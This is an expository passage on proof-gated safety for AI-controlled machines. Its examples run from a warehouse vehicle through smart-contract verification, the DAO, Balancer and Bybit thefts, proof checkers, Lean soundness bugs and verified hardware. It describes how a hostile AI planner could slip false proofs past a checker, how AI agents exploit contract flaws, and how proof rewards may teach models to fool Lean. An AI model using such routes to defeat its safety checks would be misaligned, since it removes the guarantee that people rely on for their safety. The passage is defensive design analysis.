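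The proposed remedy for poor data is redundant sensors with signed readings. A cryptographic signature lets the checker detect a forged or altered reading, and Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that erase their keys when tampered with. Redundancy helps when a sensor is faulty but hasn't been tampered with. Suppose the vehicle has three sensors, at most one is faulty, and the others are accurate to within 0.1 metres. The middle reading is then within 0.1 metres of the truth, because it either comes from a good sensor or lies between the readings of two good ones. If the slipped sensor reads 1.6 metres and the others read 1.3 and 1.35, the middle reading is 1.35, so the vehicle can count on at least 1.25 metres. Driving at two metres per second requires 1.4 metres, so the planner can no longer prove that command safe.

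Three laser sensors may all miss the same glass door, so the builder should mix sensor types, for example by adding ultrasound. An old reading still has a valid signature, so each reading also needs a timestamp or serial number. A signature shows only where a reading came from. If somebody holds a mirror in front of a sensor, the sensor will sign the wrong distance.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

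Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim to have found the only sure path partly on logic. Omohundro argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of that property exists. It seems to follow that if no proof exists, there is some way to violate the property, which a powerful enough AI would eventually find.

Gödel's completeness theorem says that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So a statement with no proof is false in at least one such structure, but that structure need not be the real one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that, for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic, there is a program that runs forever although the axioms can't prove that it does. The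 structures in which it stops contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and it stops only after that many steps, which no attacker can make happen. A property may also be unproved because nobody has found the proof yet.

The argument works better for finite devices. A device with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If an exact table shows how each input changes the state, a program can list every state the device can reach. An attack exists if the list includes a dangerous state, and otherwise the list is a proof of safety. But for only 300 bits the list could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and there may be no proof short enough to use. An attack can also exist without being a practical threat. For example, an attacker could open a lock by guessing its 256-bit key, but the chance of guessing correctly is negligible.

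Neither result shows that the axioms or the table describe the physical device. On the wet floor, the vehicle crashes even though there is a proof. Conversely, if the brakes always manage 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle can safely stop from 2.5 metres per second in about 1.28 metres, but there is no proof of this from axioms that guarantee a deceleration of only 2. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in their neighbours. A proof that assumes perfect memory remains valid even when the chip behaves differently.

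The better argument for proofs is practical. Tests show how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for unusual inputs that nobody tested. A proof covers every input allowed by the mathematical model of the system. This argument is strong for software, where the model can be nearly exact, and weaker for physical things such as floors and brakes, which are harder to model exactly.

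### Reviewing a contract

Before relying on a contract, the builder and the warehouse can review it in three steps.

1. Search for states that obey the contract but cause harm. An AI system could do this for the vehicle as well as for the travel contract. It might find one that brakes hard enough to throw its load, one that reverses into somebody behind it, and one parked across a fire exit. The parties then add a clause or accept the risk.

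2. Vary the model's assumptions and find where an accepted command stops being safe. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second with 1.5 metres of clear floor, and the brake command goes out at once. The rule assumes a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and then a deceleration of 2. If only one figure is wrong, the vehicle hits the obstacle when the deceleration is below about 1.82, when the delay exceeds 0.25 seconds, or when the sensor overstates the distance by more than 0.2 metres. The brakes have the least room, since a 10% loss is enough, so they should be tested first. Small errors can also combine. A delay of 0.23 seconds is safe alone, and so is a deceleration of 1.9, but together they require about 1.51 metres. If the floor may be wet, the builder can put 1.5 into the rule instead of 2, which lowers the top speed from about 2.08 to 1.84 metres per second.

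3. Record what the parties have only assumed. Ciliberto and colleagues would list each remaining assumption with the evidence for it, the party who answers for it, and the agreed response if it fails. One entry might state that the brakes achieve at least 1.5 on any floor in the building, on the evidence of a monthly test on wet concrete, for which the warehouse manager answers. If a test fails, the vehicle stays parked until someone repairs the brakes.

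## Learning from smart contracts

Smart contracts show how such reviews turn out in practice. These programs have moved large sums on public blockchains for about ten years, and thieves have been looking for mistakes in them since at least 2016. Omohundro traces the idea to Nick Szabo, who in 1997 proposed contracts enforced by hardware or software instead of the law, and he presents provable contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts. A smart contract must specify what happens in every situation, whereas a provable contract states only the constraints.

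### How the terms enforce themselves

On Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, people control their accounts with secret keys. A contract's account holds money, a program and the program's data. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou explain in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) that only the contract's own program can write to that data. No key controls the contract's account, so money leaves it only when the program sends it.

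To use a contract, a person sends a transaction that specifies the contract, one of its functions and the inputs. Every computer on the network runs the program from the same starting state and gets the same result, and the network ignores anyone who announces a different one. If a condition in the program fails, the transaction reverts, which undoes every change it made. The program stays fixed after deployment, so neither party can renegotiate and no official can make an exception.

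All this works only for money already in the contract's account. A smart contract can't collect a debt from somebody's bank, just as a proof checker can't stop a motor that has a second power supply.

### A small escrow contract

Suppose the warehouse buys a laser sensor for 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) from a seller it doesn't know. They use an escrow contract that many other buyers share. For each sale, it works like this:

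1. The buyer pays in 1 ether. The contract marks the sale as open and sets a deadline 30 days away.
2. While the sale is open, the buyer can call *release*. The contract marks the sale as closed and pays the seller.
3. If the sale is still open after the deadline, anyone can call *refund*. The contract marks the sale as closed and pays the buyer.
4. Any other call reverts.

One property to prove is that no sale pays out more than its buyer paid in. Both *release* and *refund* require the sale to be open, and both close it before they send the money, so a second payment from the same sale can never begin.

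Another property is that after the deadline, a call to *refund* on an open sale always succeeds, provided the buyer's account accepts payments. The proof needs this premise because the account may itself be a contract, and if its program rejects incoming payments, every refund reverts.

The order of operations in steps 2 and 3 matters. If *refund* paid first and closed the sale afterwards, a buyer whose account is a program could ask for another refund while the first payment was still in progress. The sale would still be open, so the contract would pay again out of other buyers' deposits, a flaw programmers call reentrancy.

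Reentrancy ruined The DAO, an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used it to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly 50 million dollars. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description in English, so some users argued that the attacker had only done what the contract allowed. But the fund's rules also locked the withdrawn ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to react. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

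### How people verify contracts

Verification starts with a formal specification, such as a rule that after a successful deposit, the user's recorded balance equals the old balance plus the amount sent. *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) compares two leading tools that check such rules. SolCMC is part of the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, and the Certora Prover runs as a cloud service. Both turn the contract and the rule into logical formulas that treat the inputs as unknowns, so a single analysis covers every possible deposit. A solver, a program that handles such formulas automatically, then tries to find a case that breaks the rule or to prove that none exists.

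The comparison used 323 pairs of contract and property, many of them with deliberate violations. Certora's language couldn't express 60 of the properties. Of the rest, Certora judged 191 correctly and rejected 65 that were true. Of the 104 properties it confirmed, 7 were false. SolCMC couldn't express 153 properties, and it confirmed 2 or 7 false ones, depending on the solver. Some of Certora's errors came from overlooking reentrancy. These faults, which later versions may have fixed, show that the solver and the translation into logic belong to the trusted computing base.

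Neither tool could express the general property that money never gets stuck, meaning that from every state the contract can reach, some user can get the money out.

A proof about source code also doesn't cover the compiler, which translates the code into the bytecode that the network runs. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou note that Solidity's compiler has a public record of bugs. They built EquiVM, a framework in which AI agents write Lean proofs that a contract's bytecode behaves according to a readable specification. The framework has a proved lemma for each bytecode instruction, and the agents chain these lemmas to follow the program symbolically from start to finish.

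Agents completed proofs for 35 real contracts without changing their source or bytecode. For the nine that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured in detail, each proof took 6 to 35 hours of active work. Four needed only the initial prompt, and the other five needed a few human inputs. When one contract's source changed, an agent repaired its proof in under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original. Users still have to trust the mathematical model of Ethereum's virtual machine, Lean's checker and, for some large computations, Lean's compiler. The proofs also don't cover transaction fees or the event logs that other software reads.

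A script drafts the specification from the contract's source code, so a mistaken rule in the source can end up in the specification too. Finding such a mistake takes a further proof about what the contract ought to achieve. For example, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou prove that the balances of a simple token always add up to its total supply.

### Balancer

The reviewers of Balancer, an exchange where people trade against shared pools of tokens, did prove properties of that kind, but they missed the one that mattered. On 3 November 2025 attackers drained its pools on several blockchains. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) put the loss at about $128 million that day. According to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*, Balancer itself lost about $113 million, and two exchanges that had copied its code lost most of the rest.

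The contract rounded an amount down where it should have rounded up, so traders paid slightly too little. The code included the comment "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 hardly matters, but the attackers made a pool's balances very small, and rounding 9.9 down to 9 loses 9%.

Several firms had reviewed Balancer. Trail of Bits found the same flaw in a related type of pool in 2021, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the flaw, so it recorded the severity as undetermined. In 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that the attackers later drained, but that review didn't cover the math library containing the flaw.

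Certora, the company behind the prover, also worked on Balancer's pools in 2022. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two main properties the company proved: users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets. Neither restricts rounding in individual trades. To make the proofs manageable, Certora had also replaced the library's functions with simpler stand-ins, which can hide small rounding errors. In hindsight, Certora says, two other properties would have exposed the flaw: a trader who swaps one token for another and back never ends up with more than before, and no operation reduces the value of a share.

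### Where the money goes

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) classifies 218 thefts from January 2022 to March 2026, with losses of about $7.76 billion, into twelve causes. The table gives seven of these causes.

| Main cause | Thefts | Losses (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 1,894 |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | 1,511 |
| Access control: the wrong person could use a function | 30 | 994 |
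| False or manipulated prices | 43 | 666 |
| Errors in the contract's logic | 37 | 298 |
| Arithmetic errors | 7 | 288 |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 256 |

Proofs about a contract's code mainly address the last three rows, which make up about 11% of all losses. Adding access control brings the share to about 24%. Bartoletti and colleagues attribute the vast majority of losses from attacks to logic errors. Much of the difference is probably because Beyer includes stolen keys and exchanges, and lists several kinds of coding error separately.

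Of the 218 thefts, 105 hit projects that already had a public audit. Nobody has counted the audited projects that thieves tried and failed to rob, so this figure doesn't show that audits are useless. Beyer, who works for a security firm, finds that nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects had causes that a review of contract code doesn't normally cover.

### False outside data

The escrow contract can't detect whether the sensor has arrived. It can't look up the courier's website, because the computers on the network might receive different answers and compute different results. Someone has to write the information onto the blockchain first, and programmers call such a source an oracle. If the seller and the buyer let the courier's account trigger the payment, the contract will pay for an empty box that the courier reports as delivered.

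Prices cause the most expensive problems of this kind. Suppose a contract lends up to half the value of a borrower's deposit. Someone deposits 1,000 tokens worth a dollar each, so he can borrow 500 dollars. If he can push the reported price to 10 dollars for a few minutes, he can borrow 5,000 dollars and never repay the loan, forfeiting only tokens worth 1,000 dollars. The contract calculates correctly throughout, and the oracle may have reported a real price from a market so small that one person could move it.

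This is the same failure of fidelity as with the slipped sensor, but here the person who benefits causes it. Taking the median price from several large markets, as the vehicle does with its sensor readings, makes manipulation more expensive.

### The Bybit theft

The largest theft in Beyer's data involved no known flaw in the contract's code. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 1.5 billion dollars. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a contract that required three authorised people to sign each transaction, and the signers managed the contract through a website run by a supplier, Safe.

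The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the website for Bybit's signers only. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer. What they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet contract, and the attackers took 401,347 ether. Some hardware signing devices can display the real request on their own screens, but in this case it would have appeared as data that people can't easily read. Bybit also had an AI system that screened withdrawals for fraud. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, a security researcher points out that such systems look for unusual transactions, and a properly approved one can look normal.

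AI agents have since proved that the bytecode of the nine contracts, including Safe's wallet contract, matches a specification. Such a proof would not have helped Bybit, because the contract was supposed to execute a transaction that had three valid signatures. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that could only make ordinary transfers, so that the signing devices could show each request in readable form. They also recommend automatically checking every transaction against fixed policies.

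The same problem arises in the warehouse if a supervisor's signature can override the vehicle's stopping rule. The supervisor needs to see the actual command on a screen that the planner can't alter, and some commands should stay impossible no matter who signs them.

### AI systems that look for flaws

In February 2026 OpenAI and two crypto firms, Paradigm and OtterSec, released EVMbench, a test built on 120 flaws from past audit contests. The best AI agent detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Most of the contests predated the models' release, so the models may have seen the answers in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) therefore added 22 real thefts that happened after the models came out. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind them, but none of 110 attempts at a complete, profitable attack succeeded. The scores don't penalise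 false alarms, so they overstate how useful the agents would be to an auditor.

*CyberChainBench* (2026), a later test with 541 cases, found that most models scored between 31% and 38% at detecting vulnerabilities. The best model at repair scored 22.6% on easy cases and 11.1% on hard ones, while the top models at exploitation scored above 25% on hard cases. Only 86 of the cases date from 2025 or later, so models may again have benefited from recalling older cases. Models released since both tests may well do better. But if exploiting vulnerabilities stays easier than repairing them, a contract that nobody can change becomes riskier as models improve.

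### From money to machines

The warehouse contract could have a flaw much like Balancer's. Suppose the vehicle calculates its position from the rotation of its wheels, and each move adds an error of up to 1 millimetre. That error is small enough to ignore in a proof about a single move, but after 500 moves the vehicle may be half a metre from its calculated position. The contract therefore needs a clause about accumulated error as well as one about each command.

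Contracts are also less final than their fixed code suggests. Rekt News' *Balancer* reports that after the Balancer theft, one blockchain froze the attacker's accounts, the operators of another refused his transactions, and a third undid the damage with an emergency software change. The project StakeWise reclaimed about 19 million dollars using emergency powers its managers had kept. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts total recoveries by February 2026 at about 45 million dollars, out of more than 125 million stolen.

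Such powers help victims, but attackers look for them too. Bybit's attackers used the wallet's ability to replace its own program. In April 2022, someone used borrowed governance votes to take 181 million dollars from Beanstalk. If a warehouse manager can change the stopping rule, the vehicle's guarantee depends on the manager's key as much as on the proof checker.

A blockchain can restore stolen money because ownership there is whatever the network agrees to record, but no such agreement can undo an injury. Even recovering money depends on speed and luck. Communications of the ACM reports that investigators had recovered or frozen only about 40 million dollars of Bybit's loss. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the damage from unknown flaws by capping how much can move at once, requiring delays and including a way to pause the contract. The warehouse could similarly keep a low speed limit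 for the first few months, even when a proof would allow a higher one, and make every rule change wait a week. Delays would not work for braking commands, however, and pausing a machine is safe only if it has somewhere safe to stop.

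## Building the proof checker and the processor that runs it

Once the contract is ready, the builder needs a program that checks proofs and a processor that runs it correctly. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle's control step had to run at least 20 times a second, so a check that must finish within one step can take at most 50 milliseconds.

### Checking a proof line by line

With a sensor reading of 1.6 metres, every speed up to 2 metres per second was safe. Suppose somebody has proved this once and stored the result on the vehicle as a theorem. Speeds are whole numbers of tenths of a metre per second, and *Safe*(*x*) stands for the stopping rule at speed *x*. The device holds three statements:

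- Next: *a* ≤ *a* + 1.
- Chain: if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c*.
- Cap: if *x* ≤ 20, then *Safe*(*x*).

The planner requests 1.8 metres per second. The device derives the obligation *Safe*(18), and the planner sends this proof:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 ≤ 19 | Next, with *a* = 18 |
| 2 | 19 ≤ 20 | Next, with *a* = 19 |
| 3 | 18 ≤ 20 | Chain, with *a* = 18, *b* = 19, *c* = 20, from lines 1 and 2 |
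| 4 | *Safe*(18) | Cap, with *x* = 18, from line 3 |

On line 1, the checker substitutes 18 for *a* in Next and compares the result with the line, reading 19 as 18 + 1. Line 2 works the same way. On line 3, it fills in Chain and gets two premises, 18 ≤ 19 and 19 ≤ 20, and a conclusion, 18 ≤ 20. It confirms that the premises match lines 1 and 2 and that the conclusion matches line 3. On line 4, it does the same with Cap. Finally, it compares the last line with the obligation the device derived itself, and lets the command through because they match.

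The checker doesn't have to interpret *Safe*. To prove that 2.5 metres per second is safe, the planner would have to prove 25 ≤ 20, which can't be derived from the rules. The planner could still list 25 ≤ 20 as an axiom, so the device must keep its own list of axioms and reject any proof that adds one.

### Comparing checkers

Metamath verifiers work much like this example, by substituting and comparing, so one can be written in 300 lines of Python. Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro's later system in the same style, checked Metamath's whole main library in less than 200 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. But the prover has to write out every small step, including the arithmetic.

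The Lean kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, also does calculations. A proof can claim that two expressions are equal and leave the kernel to compute them. This shortens proofs, but the kernel is several thousand lines long. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, the official checker took 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes of memory in late 2026 to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The fastest of the 36 checkers took 63 seconds and 5 gigabytes.

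The time needed to check a Lean proof is also hard to predict. The official checker takes 14 seconds on one of the Arena's tests, a file of only 111 kilobytes, while the fastest checker takes about a millisecond.

A third option is a certificate from a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. To prove that a rule holds, the prover writes a formula describing a violation and shows that no values satisfy it. The certificate lists intermediate formulas, each with pointers to the earlier ones it follows from, so the checker can look those up instead of searching for them. Certificates can be enormous, and in 2016 mathematicians produced one of about 200 terabytes for a single problem about colouring whole numbers. The method suits digital circuits because their signals are already true or false values.

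The device does even less work if it checks a succinct proof, a short cryptographic message showing that a long computation gave a particular result. Here, the message would show that a full run of a proof checker ended in acceptance. The prover encodes the run as equations between polynomials and commits to the polynomials so that it can't change them. It must then show that the equations hold at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so with *q* points to choose from, a false equation passes one test with probability at most *d*/*q*. For *d* = 1,000,000 and *q* = 2¹²⁸, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

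The device's work hardly grows with the length of the original proof, but the prover's work grows a lot. FlashProve's proofs are of this general kind and have a 72-fold overhead. The device also relies on cryptographic assumptions and a correct encoding. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) addresses part of this risk for one such system with a Lean-checked soundness theorem for its equations.

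### What a small device can check in time

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* gives times for an independent Lean checker written in Rust. Most of the small test proofs take 0.4 to 2 milliseconds and about 3 megabytes of memory. The Arena calculates these times from instruction counts, at 6 billion instructions a second, so 0.4 milliseconds means 2.4 million instructions. If the vehicle's processor runs 100 million instructions a second, these proofs would take 24 to 120 milliseconds, so the fastest would meet the deadline and the slowest would miss it. Much of this time is probably start-up, which a permanently running checker would avoid. Memory may be the bigger obstacle, since many small embedded processors have less than a megabyte.

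The four-line proof is far easier to check. Even if each line took 10,000 instructions, the check would take 0.4 milliseconds. The builder can therefore have a workstation check the proof of Cap once with a full Lean kernel before installation, so that the vehicle only has to check short proofs that apply Cap. The workstation's kernel still belongs to the trusted computing base, but before installation there is time to check the proof with several different kernels.

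A hostile planner could also send proofs designed to take as long as possible to check, so the device needs a time limit and must reject any proof it hasn't finished checking by then. Knowing the maximum checking time in advance would be better. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker that makes this possible, built for the Linux kernel. The kernel accepts small programs from users, descendants of the packet filters that Necula and Lee tested. Linux analyses these programs itself and rejects some safe ones because its analysis is too crude. A newer design lets programs include a proof about the part that is difficult to analyse. Keel checks these proofs, and is proven to accept only valid ones, never leak memory, and use time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. This bound lets the builder work out the largest proof the device can always check within 50 milliseconds and have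 it reject anything larger without reading it.

### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaborative project in Lean, describes such bugs as rare but "not entirely non-existent". One such bug is enough to defeat the scheme, because any statement, including *Safe*(25), follows from a contradiction.

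AI systems have made these bugs easier to find. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already worked.

Six days later they fixed a more serious bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar. The kernel mishandled certain nested data types, and the bug could be exploited even with Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be cheating. The checker nanoda didn't have the same bug. But according to Lean's notes, Kumar demonstrated that a single proof can exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

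Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing by AI. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two exploits. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves a bug from that summer that may be one of the three. The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, and when two expressions had the same numerical fingerprint, a comparison that should have failed could succeed. The developers replaced that part of the kernel.

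Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet 256 dollars on whether somebody will, within a year, post a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of expert attention. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that this will happen. He argues that AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards fooling Lean. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, expects more bugs too, but he thinks experts would catch the proof. It has to end up as a plain data file, which they can inspect in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to look odd under other kinds of inspection. Kumar had used his bug in a fake proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and everyone who reviewed it could tell that it relied on a trick.

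Thomas's argument doesn't help much in the vehicle's case, because the vehicle acts within milliseconds and nobody inspects the file first. Experts could find the trick in the log, but only after the vehicle has moved.

### Defences against false proofs

The builder's best protection against soundness bugs is a simple logic. Lean needs elaborate data types for modern mathematics, and they have caused several of its bugs. A stopping rule needs only numbers, inequalities and a few rules of inference. The device should also accept proofs only as plain lists of steps. A Lean source file can run arbitrary code while Lean reads it, and a planner that can run code beside the checker may be able to bypass it without exploiting a soundness bug.

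Running several checkers helps if they have different bugs. Nine of the 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena accepted at least one invalid test proof. One of the fastest, rpylean, wrongly accepted four of 97. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a proof is valid. Kumar's double exploit shows that even checkers with different bugs can fail on the same proof if an attacker has studied both.

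Developers can also prove the checker correct. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a verified checker for a simpler logic than Lean's. Keel's proofs cover both its design and its C code. They rely on Lean's three standard axioms and two assumptions about how C programs interact with outside code. Keel's developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the proofs, and they report bugs in BCF, the existing checker that Keel is meant to replace. Work on verifying lean4lean does not yet cover the difficult data types.

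A verified checker still depends on the logic used to verify it, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. For safety claims, the remaining assumption, that the logic is consistent, is fairly mild. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that a claim of the form "the program never reaches a bad state" is true if it has a proof in a consistent logic. If the claim were false, some finite run would reach a bad state, and the logic could prove this by following the run step by step. A logic that also proved the claim would therefore be inconsistent.

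The device must also reject extra axioms, even ones that look like a technical convenience. Lean has a command that compiles a calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used this command for a large case check because it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel, but the proof then also relied on two compilers and an arithmetic library. Lean doesn't check that the compiled code matches the current definitions. The paper shows that a toy checker compiled from an outdated definition can make Lean accept a contradiction. It therefore includes a second proof that uses only the kernel.

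Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a similar failure. Lean's logical definition of one text-handling function and its compiled code gave different answers, and the firm used that contradiction to derive a "proof" of the theorem. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms included one beyond the standard three. A device that permits only those three would have rejected the proof.

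### The software underneath

A proof about the checker's source code doesn't cover the software the checker runs on. *Who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a program written in Lean for handling ZIP archives. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A 156-byte file triggered the error. The builder can avoid this risk by writing the checker in C, as Keel's developers do, because the checker then doesn't need the Lean runtime.

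If other software shares the checker's processor, an operating-system kernel has to keep that software out of the checker's memory. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof that the C code meets its specification took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, with about 11 person-years spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct for some processors.

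Tegmark and Omohundro call such work a "gargantuan effort" and hope that AI will do it instead. But the vehicle's checker is much smaller. At seL4's rate of about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines, verifying a 300-line checker would take one person roughly five months. This is a crude guess because kernels are unusually hard to verify.

### Verified devices

A device that only checks proofs doesn't need an operating system. In 2021 Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT built a controller without one that receives network packets and switches a lamp on or off. They ran its simple processor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user can configure after manufacture. They proved a single theorem that covers the program, its compiler and the processor, and limits the signals that the processor can exchange with the network adapter and the lamp. A reader can therefore judge the result from the specification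 of those signals, without studying the compiler or the processor's internals.

The lamp responds to anyone who sends a correctly formed packet. In 2024 Erbsen and another group of colleagues went further by verifying a garage-door opener that acts only on authenticated commands. Their theorem covers the networking code, the elliptic-curve cryptography and an upper limit on memory use. The proof stops at the machine code, so here they assume that the processor works correctly.

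These two are the existing devices most similar to a proof-gated vehicle. The garage-door opener already has the right structure, because a small verified program receives a command from an untrusted network and checks it before operating the door. But the program checks who sent the command, so an authorised user can still close the door on a car. To make the opener proof-gated, the builder would replace the sender check with a proof checker, add a trusted sensor, and derive a proof obligation from the sensor's reading.

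CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler. In 2019 its developers connected the compiler to Silver, a small verified processor, and proved theorems linking the behaviour of a program's source code to the circuit that runs it. The programs they ran on an FPGA included a proof checker. So a verified checker on a verified processor already exists. However, nobody connected it to a motor, and Silver is a demonstration design much slower than commercial chips.

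Chip companies routinely use formal verification, but they typically prove only selected parts of a chip correct, such as arithmetic units, and test the rest by simulation. Intel has invested heavily in formal methods since 1994, when a flaw in the division circuit of its Pentium processor cost the company $475 million.

Some chip engineers therefore object that they can formally verify only small parts of a modern design, and that AI will advance faster than verification. This is a good reason not to expect a fully verified laptop processor soon. The vehicle's checker, however, can run on a simple processor that executes one instruction after another, without the features that make fast chips complicated. It will be slower, but it only has to check short proofs. Devices that monitor large AI chips have to handle far more data, so this solution doesn't work for them.

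### Proof-carrying hardware

A builder who uses an FPGA may later want to replace its circuit, for example to support another sensor. Proof-carrying hardware applies Necula's idea to this case. The supplier sends a circuit configuration with a proof that the circuit obeys a safety rule, and the user checks the proof before loading the circuit.

Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, use a condition *F* on the circuit's internal state as the proof. The user checks three things:

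1. *F* holds in every starting state.
2. If *F* holds now, it still holds after one tick of the clock.
3. *F* rules out every unsafe state.

For example, suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each tick and returns to 0 after 6, and the rule is that it must never show 5. That rule alone can't serve as *F*, because 3 satisfies it but the next tick gives 5. The condition "the number is even" works because 0 is even, adding 2 keeps a number even, and 5 is odd. The user doesn't have to follow the counter through all its states, and the check is just as easy for a counter with 100 bits.

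A program called IC3 finds such conditions automatically. For a circuit that multiplies 128-bit numbers, it ran for 73,910 seconds (more than 20 hours), while the user's check took 0.17 seconds. The gap between finding and checking was smaller on five public benchmark problems. In one, finding the condition took 2.92 seconds and checking it took 1.11. The proofs for the multipliers were smaller than 1.5 kilobytes, compared with up to 700 megabytes for an earlier method.

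As with Necula's method, tampering in transit can't make the user's program accept an unsafe circuit. However, the program calls a SAT solver for each of the three checks, so the trusted computing base contains a solver as well as a simple checker. Isenberg and Wehrheim suggest that for complicated circuits the supplier could add a certificate for the second check, which is the hardest, to reduce the work the user's program has to do.

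### Leaks through timing and shared hardware

A processor can execute every instruction correctly and still reveal secrets. In the Spectre attacks of 2018, a program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading the value there. To save time, the processor guesses the result of the check, reads outside the table, and uses the secret value it finds there as a memory address. It then detects the wrong guess and undoes the calculation, but the data loaded from that address stays in the cache, a small fast memory. Another program on the same chip can work out the secret by timing its own memory accesses.

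A hardware-software contract describes which information a processor may leak in this way. (It has nothing to do with the contracts that govern the vehicle.) Write *C*(*P*, *σ*) for the leakage that the contract predicts when program *P* runs on input *σ*, and *H*(*P*, *σ*, *μ*) for what an attacker can observe on the real processor if its hidden state, such as the cache, starts as *μ*. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all *P*, *σ*, *σ′* and *μ*,

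*C*(*P*, *σ*) = *C*(*P*, *σ′*) ⇒ *H*(*P*, *σ*, *μ*) = *H*(*P*, *σ′*, *μ*).

If the contract predicts no difference between two secrets, an attacker can't tell them apart on the hardware. Programmers can then check their software against the contract without studying the processor.

An earlier proof of this kind, for a simple processor, filled 25 dense pages that few people could check by hand. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (Correnson, Zeng and Hofmann, 2026) presents a method for writing such proofs in the proof assistant Rocq and applies it to two simple processor models. One of them guesses which way a program will branch. Its contract assumes that the processor also runs the wrong branch for a fixed number of steps, so the predicted leakage includes anything a wrong guess could reveal. Commercial processors are far more complicated than either model.

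The planner already has the proofs it sends, so it doesn't matter much if the checker leaks them. But a vehicle that signs its sensor readings or its log has a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the readings or the log. The builder can avoid the Spectre problem by giving the checker its own processor without speculative execution. Signing must still take the same time for every key, because an attacker can also measure how long each signature takes.

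### Electrical faults and analogue behaviour

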